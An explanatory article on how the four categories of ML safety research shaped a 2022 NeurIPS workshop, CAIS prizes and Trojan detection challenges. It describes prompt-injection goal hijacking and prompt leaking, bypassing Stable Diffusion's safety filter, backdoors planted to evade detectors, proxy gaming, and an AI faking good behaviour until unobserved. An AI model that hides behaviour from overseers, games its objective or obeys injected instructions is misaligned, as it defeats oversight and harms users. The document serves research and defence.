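# How the four categories of machine learning safety shaped workshops, prizes and grants for robustness research

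## What are the four categories, and what does robustness mean among them?

Machine learning safety research tries to keep trained systems from causing harm, whether through accidents, attacks or badly chosen goals. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) divided this research into four categories: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the paper with Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI. In 2022 a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, took its topics from the four categories, and so did several prizes from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the non-profit that Hendrycks directs. A $20 million grant programme at the US National Science Foundation used similar language to the paper's. The categories may have changed what these schemes funded, or they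 may only have named robustness research that somebody would have funded anyway. Judging which is true requires knowing what each category covers.

The paper is a roadmap and reports no experiments. For each category, Hendrycks and colleagues explain why the problem matters and list projects that a researcher could start within a few years. They wrote it for academics. Hendrycks explained in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), a post he co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum, that much of this audience would not have welcomed a full discussion of existential risk, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. So the paper mostly uses examples like stop signs, stock-market crashes and the Boeing 737 MAX.

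Robustness suited such readers well, because many of them already worked on it. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a long-standing challenge and acknowledge that their robustness theme extends *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others. The parts they present as new concern the unexpected abilities of large models and systemic safety. According to the acknowledgements, Hendrycks held fellowships from the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, both of which later helped fund the grant programme. The fellowships link the roadmap to the programme's funders, but they are not evidence that Hendrycks helped design the programme.

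### Four things to do about a hazard

A hazard, in the paper's vocabulary, is anything with the potential to cause harm. How much risk it creates depends on more than the hazard itself, and Hendrycks's 2022 post gives the relation as a product:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

A footnote in the paper illustrates this with a wet floor. Young adults are at less risk on it than the elderly because a fall injures them less (robustness). People who heed a warning sign stay off the floor (monitoring). A fan dries the floor faster (systemic safety). The example doesn't cover alignment, which the footnote defines as making the system itself less hazardous.

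Robustness research helps a system withstand hazards. Suppose a company uses a neural network to detect malware, and an attacker rewrites a malicious program until the network lets it through. Robustness researchers try to build a network that such rewriting doesn't fool.

Monitoring research helps people identify hazards. One problem is anomaly detection, which means flagging an input unlike anything in the training data so that a human operator can review it or the system can fall back on a cautious action. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues noted that detectors for large images could not reliably flag even random noise as anomalous if they had not been exposed to that noise before.

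Alignment research reduces the hazard in the model by giving it goals that represent human values and getting it to pursue them safely. The usual problem is that designers can only write down a proxy for what they want. In a boat-racing game, one agent scored highly while going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats, because the score measured something other than finishing the race.

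Systemic safety research uses machine learning to reduce hazards in the software or institutions around an AI system. A model that finds and patches insecure code would count, as would one that helps political leaders forecast events during a crisis.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" argues that safety needs all four categories, because a model with good goals can still misread a once-in-a-century event, and an attacker can still break into the computer that runs it.

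### Adversaries and long tails

The paper divides robustness into two problems. Adversarial robustness concerns people or other AI systems that deliberately try to make a model fail. Long-tail robustness concerns rare and extreme situations that nobody created on purpose.

Most adversarial research up to 2021 studied one narrow problem. An attacker starts with an image $x$ that a classifier $f$ correctly labels $y$, and adds a change $\delta$ whose size is limited by $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. The attack succeeds if $f(x+\delta) \ne y$. The limit applies to the change in each pixel value when $p = \infty$, and to the overall length of the change when $p = 2$. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, the changed image looks the same to a person.

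Hendrycks and colleagues grant that simplified problems of this kind drive progress, but they worry that researchers had come to treat them as the whole subject. Someone writing malware doesn't need it to resemble harmless software as long as it gets past the detector. Someone uploading a copyrighted picture can rotate it, which changes nearly every pixel but barely bothers a viewer. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore ask for work on attacks that people can plainly see, and on attacks whose form the defender doesn't know beforehand.

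Hendrycks gives an example in *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a talk to other researchers. A classifier can often cope with a photograph that has had snow added at random, but an attacker who controls how the snow falls can often find settings that fool it badly. Hendrycks proposes training a model, then testing it on several attacks of this sort that were not used in training.

In other respects, the usual game gives the attacker too many advantages. The attacker commonly has full access to the network, whereas many real attackers can only send inputs and read the outputs, and a defender may be able to limit how many they send. Real vehicles also carry several cameras, so a defence could check for inconsistencies between them. The paper also suggests defences that change while the system is running, and certificates, which are proofs that no attack within a stated limit can succeed.

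Long tails are named after the shape of a statistical distribution in which a few kinds of event are common and many others are so rare that a training set holds few or no examples of each. The paper's financial example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, reacted to one another and wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. Its everyday example is the stop sign, which may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel. A self-driving car should ignore some stop signs, such as one printed on a shirt, one on an open gate or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), a short summary for Berkeley's AI research blog, adds pictures of an ambulance in front of a green light, birds on the road and a pedestrian's reflection.

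According to Hendrycks and colleagues, more ordinary data has not solved the problem, since models trained on petabytes of driving data still failed on such scenes. They would rather see benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) built from extreme conditions that cause large drops in accuracy, simulated data for scenes too rare to film, and models that adapt after deployment. They also want tests of what they call competent errors, in which an agent skilfully does the wrong thing. Their example is a digital assistant that knows how to pay for a flight but books one to the wrong city.

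Progress on one problem need not bring progress on the other, as a self-driving car shows. Suppose an attacker searches for a pattern that makes the car's vision model read a stop sign as a speed limit, then sticks a patch with that pattern on a sign. If engineers retrain the model on that patch, the attacker can search for another. A fixed collection of doctored signs therefore soon stops being a useful test, because the model's safety depends on how it does on the worst sign an attacker can find.

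The same car might also meet a freak hailstorm on a road where the traffic lights have failed. The training data contain nothing like these conditions, so researchers have to find or simulate such scenes, or build a model that adapts when it encounters one. Nobody chose the conditions to fool the model, and they won't change in response to a fix. Comparing several cameras might expose the patch, but it would probably help less in hail that covers every lens.

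The paper's appendix supports separating long-tail robustness from adversarial robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues list five kinds of hazard and tick those that each research problem helps with. For long-tail robustness, they tick known unknowns, unknown unknowns, long tails and emergence (hazards that appear only as a system grows). For adversarial robustness, they tick adversaries and known unknowns, the only kind of hazard the two problems share.

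"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" expresses hope that work on adversarial attacks will also help somewhat with unusual events, since a system built for the worst case an attacker can devise may handle bad luck better, and an attacker may strike during a storm. Snow chosen adversarially to cause errors falls somewhere between the two problems. But a funder can support work on one and not the other, as the National Science Foundation did when it excluded work on adversaries.

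### Why Trojans count as monitoring

A Trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a trigger is present. The paper describes a hypothetical face-recognition system that guards a building. It works properly until someone wearing a certain piece of jewellery walks up, and then it opens the door. An attacker can write such behaviour directly into the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or upload a few poisoned images to a public site and wait for a developer to scrape them into a training set.

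Hendrycks and colleagues put Trojans under monitoring rather than robustness, despite the attacker's prominent role, because the defender has to discover a weakness planted in the model before it is deployed. An ordinary adversarial attack arrives while the model is in use and exploits a weakness that nobody planted, so the model has to withstand it. In his talk, Hendrycks describes a driving model with a Trojan that passes every test and then misbehaves when a sticky note appears at a particular spot on a stop sign. To a passer-by, this looks the same as the doctored sign above, but the weakness was planted before deployment, when a defender could have found it.

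The second reason concerns more advanced AI. A system that understood its situation might behave well under observation and change course later, which safety researchers call a treacherous turn. Hendrycks treats Trojans as a small model of this that people can study today, because researchers who can't find behaviour hidden by other humans have little hope of finding what a very clever AI hides. His 2022 post also includes the objection that real hidden behaviour may look nothing like the kind humans plant, so the detection methods may not carry over.

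The paper places backdoors under monitoring, although it also asks for ways to remove them from a model, which is more repair than detection. This choice considerably affects any count of robustness funding. A prize for detecting Trojans counts as monitoring under this scheme, even though every contestant faces an attacker, and counting it as robustness makes the total much higher.

### How the wording shifted

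Hendrycks and colleagues renamed the fourth category after the paper's first release. An earlier version calls it "external safety" and describes it as reducing hazards in deployment. The later version calls it "systemic safety", with almost the same description, and the problems under it are still cybersecurity and better decision-making. CAIS later used another label, "safety applications", in its benchmark prizes.

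The definition of alignment changed in a less orderly way. The abstracts of both versions define it as "steering ML systems". The appendix footnote instead describes it as making systems inherently less hazardous, as do the later 2022 post and the ML Safety website, which introduced the field to newcomers. Training a chatbot to follow instructions more closely fits the first definition but not always the second, since a chatbot that follows a malicious instruction is no less hazardous. In his talk, Hendrycks complains that "alignment" has come to include whatever makes a model satisfy its users' preferences, which he disparagingly calls "business alignment".

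Some problems changed category. The 2021 paper discusses honest model outputs under monitoring, whereas the website and the 2022 post list honesty under alignment. The paper treats proxy gaming, the boat-race problem, as part of alignment, but Hendrycks opens the robustness section of his talk with it, arguing that a system maximising a flawed proxy acts as that proxy's adversary. A prize or grant on proxy gaming could reasonably fall under either category. The core of robustness changed less, and the website still lists adversaries and long tails under robustness and Trojans under monitoring.

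### How its own advocates rated adversarial robustness

The appendix to the paper scores twelve research problems from one to three on importance (how much risk progress would remove), neglectedness (how few people are working on the problem) and tractability (how much progress one can expect). Long-tail robustness scores two on all three. Adversarial robustness, the best-known problem in the first category, scores two for importance, one for neglectedness and two for tractability. No other problem in the table scores one for neglectedness, which the paper reserves for the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. Adversarial robustness also has the lowest total of the twelve. However, the paper doesn't add up the scores and describes the table as a rough sketch, so the total is only weak evidence of how the problems compare.

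*Open Problems in AI X-Risk* still rates adversarial robustness one for neglectedness and two for tractability, but raises its rating for importance to three. The paper's argument is that designers may train one network as a proxy for human values and have a second system maximise the score the first one gives. The second system will then search, as an attacker would, for inputs on which the first is wrong. If those errors are hard enough to find, the easiest way to get a high score is to do what the designers meant. Networks that monitor for destructive behaviour need the same protection.

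The post supports the low neglectedness score by comparing citation counts. The most cited paper on anomaly detection had somewhat more than 1,000 citations, while one on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000. The post lists as exceptions the robustness of very large models, which academics rarely studied because they lacked the computing power, and attacks of unknown form or with large budgets, which few people worked on.

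The post also lists objections: most of the field studied particular small changes to images, it was unclear how much of that work would transfer to text, and the known defences made models markedly less accurate. The lower accuracy has an upside for Hendrycks, because he wants safety research to avoid capabilities externalities, the side effect of making models more capable in general, and defences that lower accuracy are unlikely to have that effect.

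The first of these objections is hard to reconcile with a score of three for importance. It repeats a complaint from the 2021 paper and implies that the high score applies to a kind of robustness research that most of the field was not doing. The label "robustness" alone therefore doesn't show whether money is going to a crowded topic or a neglected one.

### Five tests of steering

Since the label tells so little, it takes several questions to find out whether the categories steered a workshop, a prize or a grant programme:

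1. Does the scheme borrow the paper's words?
2. Does it use the categories to decide what is in scope and what is out?
3. Does it reserve money or places for each category?
4. Do its awards, once made, follow the categories?
5. Does it pay for work that otherwise would not have been done?

A scheme can pass the first test by copying a paragraph into its announcement. Passing the second or third commits the organisers before anyone applies. Checking the fourth requires counting what they accepted or paid for, and the count depends on rulings like the one on Trojans. A scheme might also pass the fourth test by luck, if applicants sent in a balanced mix.

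The fifth question is the hardest to answer, because nobody can observe what researchers would have done without the money. The neglectedness scores offer a rough guide. In 2021, another defence against small pixel changes would very likely have found funding somewhere, but a test of large models against attacks of unknown form was much less likely to get it from the usual sources.

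## What did the 2022 NeurIPS workshop on ML safety invite, accept and reward?

NeurIPS hosted the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety on 9 December 2022, about fourteen months after Hendrycks and colleagues released their paper. Hendrycks, Carlini and Steinhardt, who co-wrote the paper, organised the workshop with Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and Dawn Song of Berkeley.

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, and the large conferences let independent groups run workshops on narrower subjects. The organisers choose a topic, recruit reviewers and invite papers, and authors present the accepted papers to the other participants. In its 2022 guidance, NeurIPS asked organisers to find enough reviewers to give every paper three reviews without committing anyone to more than three papers.

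A workshop paper carries less prestige than one at the main conference, but it gives a doctoral student an early audience and a line on a CV. Authors can often publish a longer version elsewhere later, so submitting has little downside if the research is already done. This helps organisers fill a workshop on a new theme quickly, but it also means that many of the papers they receive would have been written without the workshop.

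### The call and the speakers

The call listed the four categories as the workshop's research topics and defined each in one sentence. NeurIPS's official event page, *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, defined robustness as designing systems that stay reliable "in the face of adversaries and highly unusual situations", which covers both robustness problems in the 2021 paper. Systemic safety included cyberattacks, cooperation and the decisions of public servants.

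Dan H announced the workshop on the Effective Altruism Forum with a shorter definition of robustness, which covered only resistance to adversaries. He also told authors to put some borderline topics, namely interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), anomaly detection and Trojans, under monitoring, and research on agents that accept correction under alignment.

The two descriptions also differ on existential risk. The official page mentions only "long-term and long-tail safety risks". Dan H told forum readers that, to the organisers' knowledge, no workshop at a top machine learning conference had emphasised and explicitly discussed existential risk before. Hendrycks had toned down the subject for academic readers in the 2021 paper, and the official page seems to do the same.

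The workshop was entirely virtual and lasted seven hours, starting at 7 a.m. Pacific time. There were six invited talks:

- Sharon Li on distributional shift, which means data that differ from the training data
- Bo Li on trustworthy machine learning through reasoning
- Dorsa Sadigh on matching robots' representations to people's
- David Krueger on how attempts to specify a goal go wrong
- David Bau on editing what a model knows
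- Sam Bowman on AI safety in general

The first two are closest to robustness, though Sharon Li's subject also bears on monitoring. Sadigh and Krueger covered alignment. None of the titles points to systemic safety. Everyone else presented posters, in two 45-minute sessions.

### $50,000 for explaining the point of a paper

The organisers offered $100,000 in prizes, a very large sum for a workshop. The organisers of another workshop that month offered one prize of $500 and two of $200, according to DMLW's *Call for Papers*.

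Half of the $100,000 was for the best papers, and the other half was for authors who explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. Dan H wrote that these explanations had to engage with existing arguments for such risks, or with strategies for reducing them. The ML Safety Newsletter described the subject a little more broadly, as reducing catastrophic or existential risks, and gave 30 September as the submission deadline.

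Neither announcement prescribed a format, but *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), published a few months earlier, included a questionnaire for this purpose called an x-risk sheet. Eight of its fifteen questions are about long-term effects, such as which hazards the research reduces and in what future scenario it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. Six are about the balance between safety and capabilities, and in one of these authors must name a way their own work might hasten the danger. The last question is for any remaining doubts.

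Hendrycks and Mazeika also filled in the sheet for five existing papers. One was *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, in which Aleksander Madry and others set out the standard form of adversarial training. In the notation used earlier for small changes to an image, with $\theta$ for the network's weights and $L$ for the penalty on a wrong answer, the method looks for

$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y) \right]$

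The inner part represents an attacker searching for the permitted change $\delta$ that most worsens the network's performance. The outer part represents training, which adjusts the weights to improve performance on those worst cases, averaged over the data.

The paper is about image classifiers. Hendrycks and Mazeika connect it to existential risk by arguing, as in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, that a network standing in for human values must withstand a system that tries to maximise the network's score. They suggest that adversarial training could eventually help make such a network more robust.

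In the completed sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that limits on pixel changes may turn out to be irrelevant to a network that scores values, in which case researchers would need another way to measure distance. They also tick the box for work that trades off strongly against capabilities or economic usefulness, and note that most real image classifiers don't use adversarial training because it reduces accuracy and takes extra computing time.

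Filling in the sheet doesn't change the algorithm, the experiments or the results. A robustness researcher with a finished paper could have entered for the second $50,000 by adding this kind of analysis, without running another experiment.

That would not necessarily have been wasted money. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that it is simplistic to demand a direct link between each piece of research and a particular disaster, since safety also depends on diffuse factors such as an organisation's culture and the cost of safety features. Having to think about existential risk may also lead an author to choose a different next project. For example, someone who writes that pixel limits might not matter has a reason to study other attacks.

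But the list of diffuse benefits is so broad that almost any competent robustness paper could claim one. For adversarial training, Hendrycks and Mazeika include a benefit to safety culture because it gives the field something to measure. The requirement to engage with existing arguments would have ruled out an empty paragraph about the importance of safety, but it couldn't ensure that researchers had chosen their work for its bearing on existential risk. There is apparently no public list of the prizewinners, so it's hard to know how strict the judges were.

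### Counting the accepted papers

The official page lists 133 posters but doesn't assign them to categories. The count below places each paper in one category according to the main problem it addresses, using the definitions in the call and Dan H's notes on borderline topics. The numbers are approximate because this classification relies mainly on titles.

| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
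| Robustness: attacks on a trained model | 36 | 27% |
| Robustness: long tails and unusual conditions | 13 | 10% |
| Data poisoning without a stated backdoor | 8 | 6% |
| Monitoring | 29 | 22% |
| Alignment | 28 | 21% |
| Systemic safety | 5 | 4% |
| None of the four | 14 | 11% |

Robustness is the largest category whether or not it includes data poisoning. It has 49 papers (37%) without data poisoning and 57 (43%) with it, and most of them are about adversarial robustness.

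Data poisoning papers are the hardest group to classify. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data, perhaps to make the finished model less accurate. This fits the call's wording about adversaries, but the attacker also acts before deployment, as with Trojans, which count as monitoring. None of the eight titles mentions a backdoor, so these papers have their own row.

Counting Trojans under monitoring rather than robustness makes little difference here. Only one title is explicitly about backdoors ("BAAT: Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels"), and moving it to robustness would raise that category's share by less than a percentage point. A competition at the same conference was devoted to detecting Trojans.

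Several papers are about attacks on monitoring tools. One is about fooling feature visualisation, a technique that makes pictures of what parts of a network respond to. *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*, a newsletter published on the day of the workshop, suggested that this might become relevant if an advanced AI tried to deceive its creators. The paper is counted under monitoring because it concerns how far people can trust an inspection method, but it could also be counted under adversarial robustness.

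The long-tail row has a different problem. "CUDA: Curriculum of Data Augmentation for Long-tailed Recognition" has "long-tailed" in its title, but its NeurIPS abstract describes a method for datasets in which some classes have far fewer examples than others. The paper tests the method on datasets such as a deliberately unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images. A rare class of ordinary photographs is quite different from the Flash Crash or a hailstorm on a road with broken traffic lights. "Context-Adaptive Deep Neural Networks via Bridge-Mode Connectivity" is a better match. It describes how to train a model whose weights can be tuned to the current setting, because a street-sign classifier that does well on average may fail in unusual light or weather.

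Four papers in the adversarial row could have gone under long tails. Two address both deliberate attacks and natural shifts. A third tests models against adversarially chosen weather, much like the snow example in Hendrycks's talk. The fourth analyses the robustness of imitation learning, but its title doesn't specify what the system must withstand.

Other classifications are open to smaller doubts. The count includes four papers on learning or choosing actions within safety constraints under alignment, although their titles refer more to constraints than to human values. It includes automated searches for a vision model's mistakes under monitoring, although their results could help engineers make the model more robust. With other reasonable classifications, robustness's share could range from about a third to about a half.

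### How the list compares with the paper's priorities

The organisers didn't use the categories as a strict filter, and papers could apparently get in without fitting the call closely. Five of the 14 papers in the last row are about privacy or getting a model to forget its training data. Others are about fairness in face identification, estimating medical-style treatment effects and the theory of why networks generalise. Some of these have an indirect connection to safety. For instance, a formula that predicts how performance changes with scale might help people anticipate new abilities.

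There's also no sign that the organisers reserved places for each category. Systemic safety, which the 2021 paper presented as its newest part, got five papers, including two on applying safety engineering methods to machine learning, a topic that only loosely fit the call. Adversarial robustness, which the paper described as the most crowded problem, got more papers than any whole category outside robustness. This looks more like the result of inviting a field to send whatever it had than of using acceptances to shift attention to neglected problems.

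The number of rejected papers isn't public, so it isn't known how selective the organisers were. They might have received an even larger proportion of adversarial papers and rejected many of them.

The adversarial papers do include some of the work the 2021 paper had asked for. At least nine of the 36 study something other than small, hidden changes to images. Three deal with visible patches that an attacker can add to a scene. The other six deal with weather, malware detectors, tabular data, a safety filter for generated images, prompts to language models and the game of Go. Several more involve agents that act over time. In the paper on the image filter, for example, Javier Rando and his co-authors found that users could easily get disturbing pictures past the filter in Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. They worked out how the filter operated and found that it was meant to block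 sexual content but did not check for violence or gore.

Long-tail robustness did worse. The 2021 paper gave it the same prominence as adversarial robustness and a better score for neglectedness. In the later *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika still mentioned unusual situations in their definition of robustness, but their table of research problems listed only adversarial robustness under that heading. Dan H's short definition also left out long tails. This narrowing could explain the ratio of 36 to 13, but the larger number of people who already worked on attacks could explain it just as easily.

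### The winners

The organisers accepted over a hundred papers and gave ten of them best-paper awards, according to *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous*, a blog post by AE Studio, the software company that produced one of the winning papers. If the $50,000 was split equally, each winning paper received $5,000.

AE Studio's winning paper was *Ignore Previous Prompt*, by Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro (2022), and the company gives its award category as "adversarial robustness". Perez and Ribeiro built a framework called PromptInject to test two attacks on language models. In goal hijacking, the attacker's text makes the model drop its assigned task and do something else. In prompt leaking, it makes the model reveal the developer's hidden instructions. Both are forms of prompt injection, and the company stresses that people without much technical skill could carry them out with simple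 inputs.

The attacker writes plain words that anyone can read, rather than adding imperceptible noise to a photograph, and the target is a large model of the sort that companies were building into products. The paper appeared in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT made such attacks popular. AE Studio described the area as profoundly neglected. A company has good reason to describe its own research that way, but Hendrycks had exempted this kind of adversarial work from his low score for neglectedness.

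The second confirmed winner, "All's Well That Ends Well: Avoiding Side Effects with Distance-Impact Penalties", is on alignment. It won for Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate, according to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*. A side effect here is damage that an agent does while pursuing its goal because nobody told it not to, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. The Oxford group worked on measures of how much an agent has changed its surroundings, so that training can penalise unnecessary changes while letting the agent finish its task. Three other accepted papers mention side effects in their titles.

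A third winner appears to be "Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs". AE Studio mentions Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, among the other award winners, and this is the only accepted paper that lists him. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others trained an opponent to exploit the weaknesses of a strong Go program, so this paper also belongs under adversarial robustness. AE Studio also refers to winners from MIT and DeepMind but doesn't name their papers.

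Adversarial robustness papers probably won at least two of the ten awards, and alignment papers won at least one. These are too few to calculate a share. Neither robustness paper is about small changes to images, which were the field's usual subject. The awards may have matched the 2021 paper's priorities more closely than the acceptances did, though the missing names could easily change that impression.

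### A workshop without the four categories

NeurIPS 2022 also hosted a workshop on Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning (TSRML), whose title uses none of the four categories. TSRML's *Schedule* lists six contributed talks, which organisers choose from the submitted papers. Three were on adversarial robustness: one about networks that process graphs, another about groups of learning agents and the third about using diffusion models as a defence. A fourth was on robustness checks for federated learning, in which many devices train a model without pooling their data. The other two were on privacy and on explaining models in conversation.

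By this measure, robustness made up half to two-thirds of the programme, compared with about two-fifths of the posters at the ML safety workshop. The comparison is rough because six talks are a small sample and organisers may choose different papers for talks than for posters. Still, it shows that robustness could be prominent at a workshop that hadn't adopted the categories.

"Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning" was a contributed talk at TSRML and a poster at the ML safety workshop. Dorsa Sadigh was an invited speaker at both events. Aleksander Madry, whose paper Hendrycks and Mazeika had used for their sample analysis, gave the first invited talk at TSRML.

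TSRML's *Related Workshops* lists eleven earlier or concurrent events, held between 2017 and 2022, on subjects such as security, privacy and formal verification. Five have "adversarial" in their titles. An author with a new attack or defence had plenty of places to submit it besides the ML safety workshop.

The categories may have made more difference for alignment. None of TSRML's six contributed talks was on alignment, whereas the ML safety workshop had 28 posters on it by the count above. Some of TSRML's posters may also have been on alignment, so the difference could be smaller than this suggests. But "Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions", which tests a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems, fit less obviously into workshops on attacks and security. Researchers doing such work may have benefited more from sharing an event with a large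 and respectable robustness literature than people who studied attacks did from the call.

The first call for papers came too late to influence much of the research submitted. Repeating the workshop each year could have shown whether authors began to choose projects to fit the categories, but there is no known second edition under the same name.

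## What did the Center for AI Safety's research competitions of 2022 and 2023 pay for?

CAIS and researchers close to it ran four competitions in 2022 and 2023. The organisers of a competition set the task, so this format gave CAIS more control over which problems researchers worked on than the workshop's call for papers did. None of the four was mainly about robustness, although one had a track on making language models misbehave.

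### Six prizes in one newsletter

In autumn 2022, the ML Safety Newsletter devoted an issue to six prizes. One was for papers at the NeurIPS workshop, and two others came from outside CAIS. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered $250,000 for tasks on which language models get worse as they improve overall. Of the four categories, this prize is closest to monitoring, since its aim was to expose failures nobody had noticed. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy tied to the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its assumptions about the future of AI.

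FTX went bankrupt that November, and Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023. It received 135 submissions (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*), and six winners shared $225,000 (EA Forum, *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Entrants wrote about when transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be, so robustness could come up only as part of a broader argument.

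The other three contests in the newsletter were closer to CAIS: Autocast, a competition on moral uncertainty, and the Trojan Detection Challenge.

Autocast was by far the largest competition, with $625,000 in advertised prizes. Entrants built models to forecast world events, using a benchmark of the same name. One sample question was whether North Korea would launch a missile with a range of at least 10,000 kilometres before 1 January 2023. The reason given in the newsletter for the contest was that such forecasts influence policy, which puts it under systemic safety.

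Much of the prize money for the Autocast competition was uncertain. On 31 December 2022, hrosspet (2022) asked in *Source of funding*, a thread on the contest's forum, whether the prizes depended on FTX. The organisers replied that they were waiting for Open Philanthropy's decision. They said CAIS would cover a $125,000 round if Open Philanthropy couldn't, but they didn't guarantee the remaining $500,000. The newsletter had described a $100,000 warm-up round with a deadline of 10 February 2023. *The Autocast Competition* (2022), the contest's page on CodaLab, a site for machine learning competitions, says that round ended on 17 April. It's unclear who won or whether the larger round took place.

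The moral uncertainty competition offered $100,000 for models that recognise when an ethical question is ambiguous. Entrants had to improve calibration, which means matching a model's confidence to how often it is right. A model that noticed the ambiguity could proceed cautiously or ask an operator to step in. The competition seems to fit the monitoring category, because Hendrycks and colleagues had given the same reason for anomaly detection, but it fits alignment about as well because its subject is human values. The first round was open until 31 May 2023. Its sponsor and results aren't known.

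### Finding Trojans in image classifiers

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022 is much better documented. Mantas Mazeika, Hendrycks and nine other researchers organised it as a NeurIPS competition. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika et al., 2023) describes the tasks and results.

For the main detection track, the organisers trained 3,000 image classifiers to recognise handwritten digits, everyday objects or traffic signs. Half contained a Trojan, which made the network give an answer the organisers had chosen when a trigger appeared in the picture. The trigger was either a small patch in one part of the picture or a pattern blended over all of it. The organisers also trained the networks with Trojans to resemble clean ones, so that the Trojans would be harder to find.

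Entrants received a third of the networks with labels showing which ones had Trojans. They used these to build a detector, then ran it on networks without labels. The detector took a whole network as its input and scored how suspicious it looked. Entrants could use ordinary pictures from the same collections, but they had none containing the triggers.

The organisers ranked detectors by a measure called AUROC. If $h(f)$ is the score that a detector gives to network $f$, then, ignoring ties,

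$\text{AUROC} = P\big(h(f_{\text{Trojan}}) > h(f_{\text{clean}})\big)$

This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen network with a Trojan a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

Two further tasks used networks that all had Trojans. In one, entrants had to name the answer the trigger produced. In the other, they had to mark where the trigger patch went in the picture. The score was the overlap between the marked area $A$ and the true area $B$, divided by the total area they covered together, or $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$.

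| Task | Chance score | Best existing method | Winner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detect a Trojan | 50% | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Name the triggered answer | about 6% | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger | no fixed value | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Detect a Trojan, final round | 50% | 60.3% | 100% |

The chance score for naming the answer is an average over the four image collections, each with 10 to 100 possible answers. Locating the trigger has no fixed chance score because the score depends on the sizes of the patch and the guess.

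In a separate track, entrants planted Trojans in small digit classifiers and tried to get them past three detectors. Each entry's score was the AUROC of the most successful detector, so lower was better. Ordinary Trojans scored 94.1%, while the three best entries scored between 49% and 55%. The scoring was flawed because it rewarded entrants for pushing two of the detectors below 50%. A defender can use a detector that does worse than chance by reversing its scores. Mazeika and colleagues found that the winning entries still beat the organisers' own Trojans after allowing for this.

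For the final round, the organisers made new networks using one of the top three attack methods. Existing detectors did little better than chance on them, but two teams reached 100%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a new detector may still easily find a Trojan that gets past today's detectors. Exness, the team that won the main detection track, had trained a basic model on simple statistics from each layer's weights. It seems to be hard to plant a Trojan without detectably changing the weights.

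Entrants in the main track had a thousand labelled networks to learn from, and the organisers made the test networks the same way. Someone who downloads a single network from a stranger has no such collection. Most winning teams also used different methods for different kinds of network, so the near-perfect scores don't show that one detector would work on all of them.

### Who paid for it, and was the topic new?

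The ranked prizes in the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Prizes* (2022) totalled $45,500, with $37,500 for detecting and analysing Trojans and $8,000 for the attack track. Most of the remaining money in the $50,000 pool was for small special awards, such as one for the best method that used fewer than 50 training networks. The contest attracted 193 teams, 70 of which submitted entries.

In June 2022, the FTX Future Fund (2022) listed a $50,000 grant for the contest's prizes, but Mazeika and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for the prize fund. Open Philanthropy may have taken over the funding when FTX collapsed, about a week after the contest ended.

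The organisers clearly thought of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) as monitoring. They chose "monitoring" as a keyword for their paper, and the contest's official website linked to the monitoring lectures in an online course on ML safety. The site also repeated Hendrycks's comparison between Trojans and a treacherous turn.

Trojan detection already had a competition, TrojAI, which US government researchers had set up in 2019, and existing detectors often exceeded 90% AUROC on known attacks. The new contest added Trojans designed to be hard to find, and a track in which entrants made them. Some of the 70 teams would probably have worked on Trojan detection anyway, though perhaps on easier versions of the problem.

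### Language models and red teaming in 2023

The second edition moved from image classifiers to large language models and had two tracks. Four of its sixteen organisers, including Hendrycks, listed CAIS as their affiliation, according to CodaLab (2023). An unnamed private funder sponsored the competition.

In the Trojan track, entrants received a language model in which the organisers had planted 1,000 Trojans. Each had a trigger, a piece of text that made the model produce a particular target text. There were 100 targets with ten triggers each. Entrants saw all the targets and 200 of the triggers, and had to work out the other 800. They submitted 20 guesses for each target.

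The organisers ranked entries by a combination of how well the guesses recovered the planted triggers and how often those guesses made the model produce the target. A guess could do well on the second measure and badly on the first, because a model may also respond to text that nobody planted. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) investigates how hard it is to tell these unintended triggers from the planted ones.

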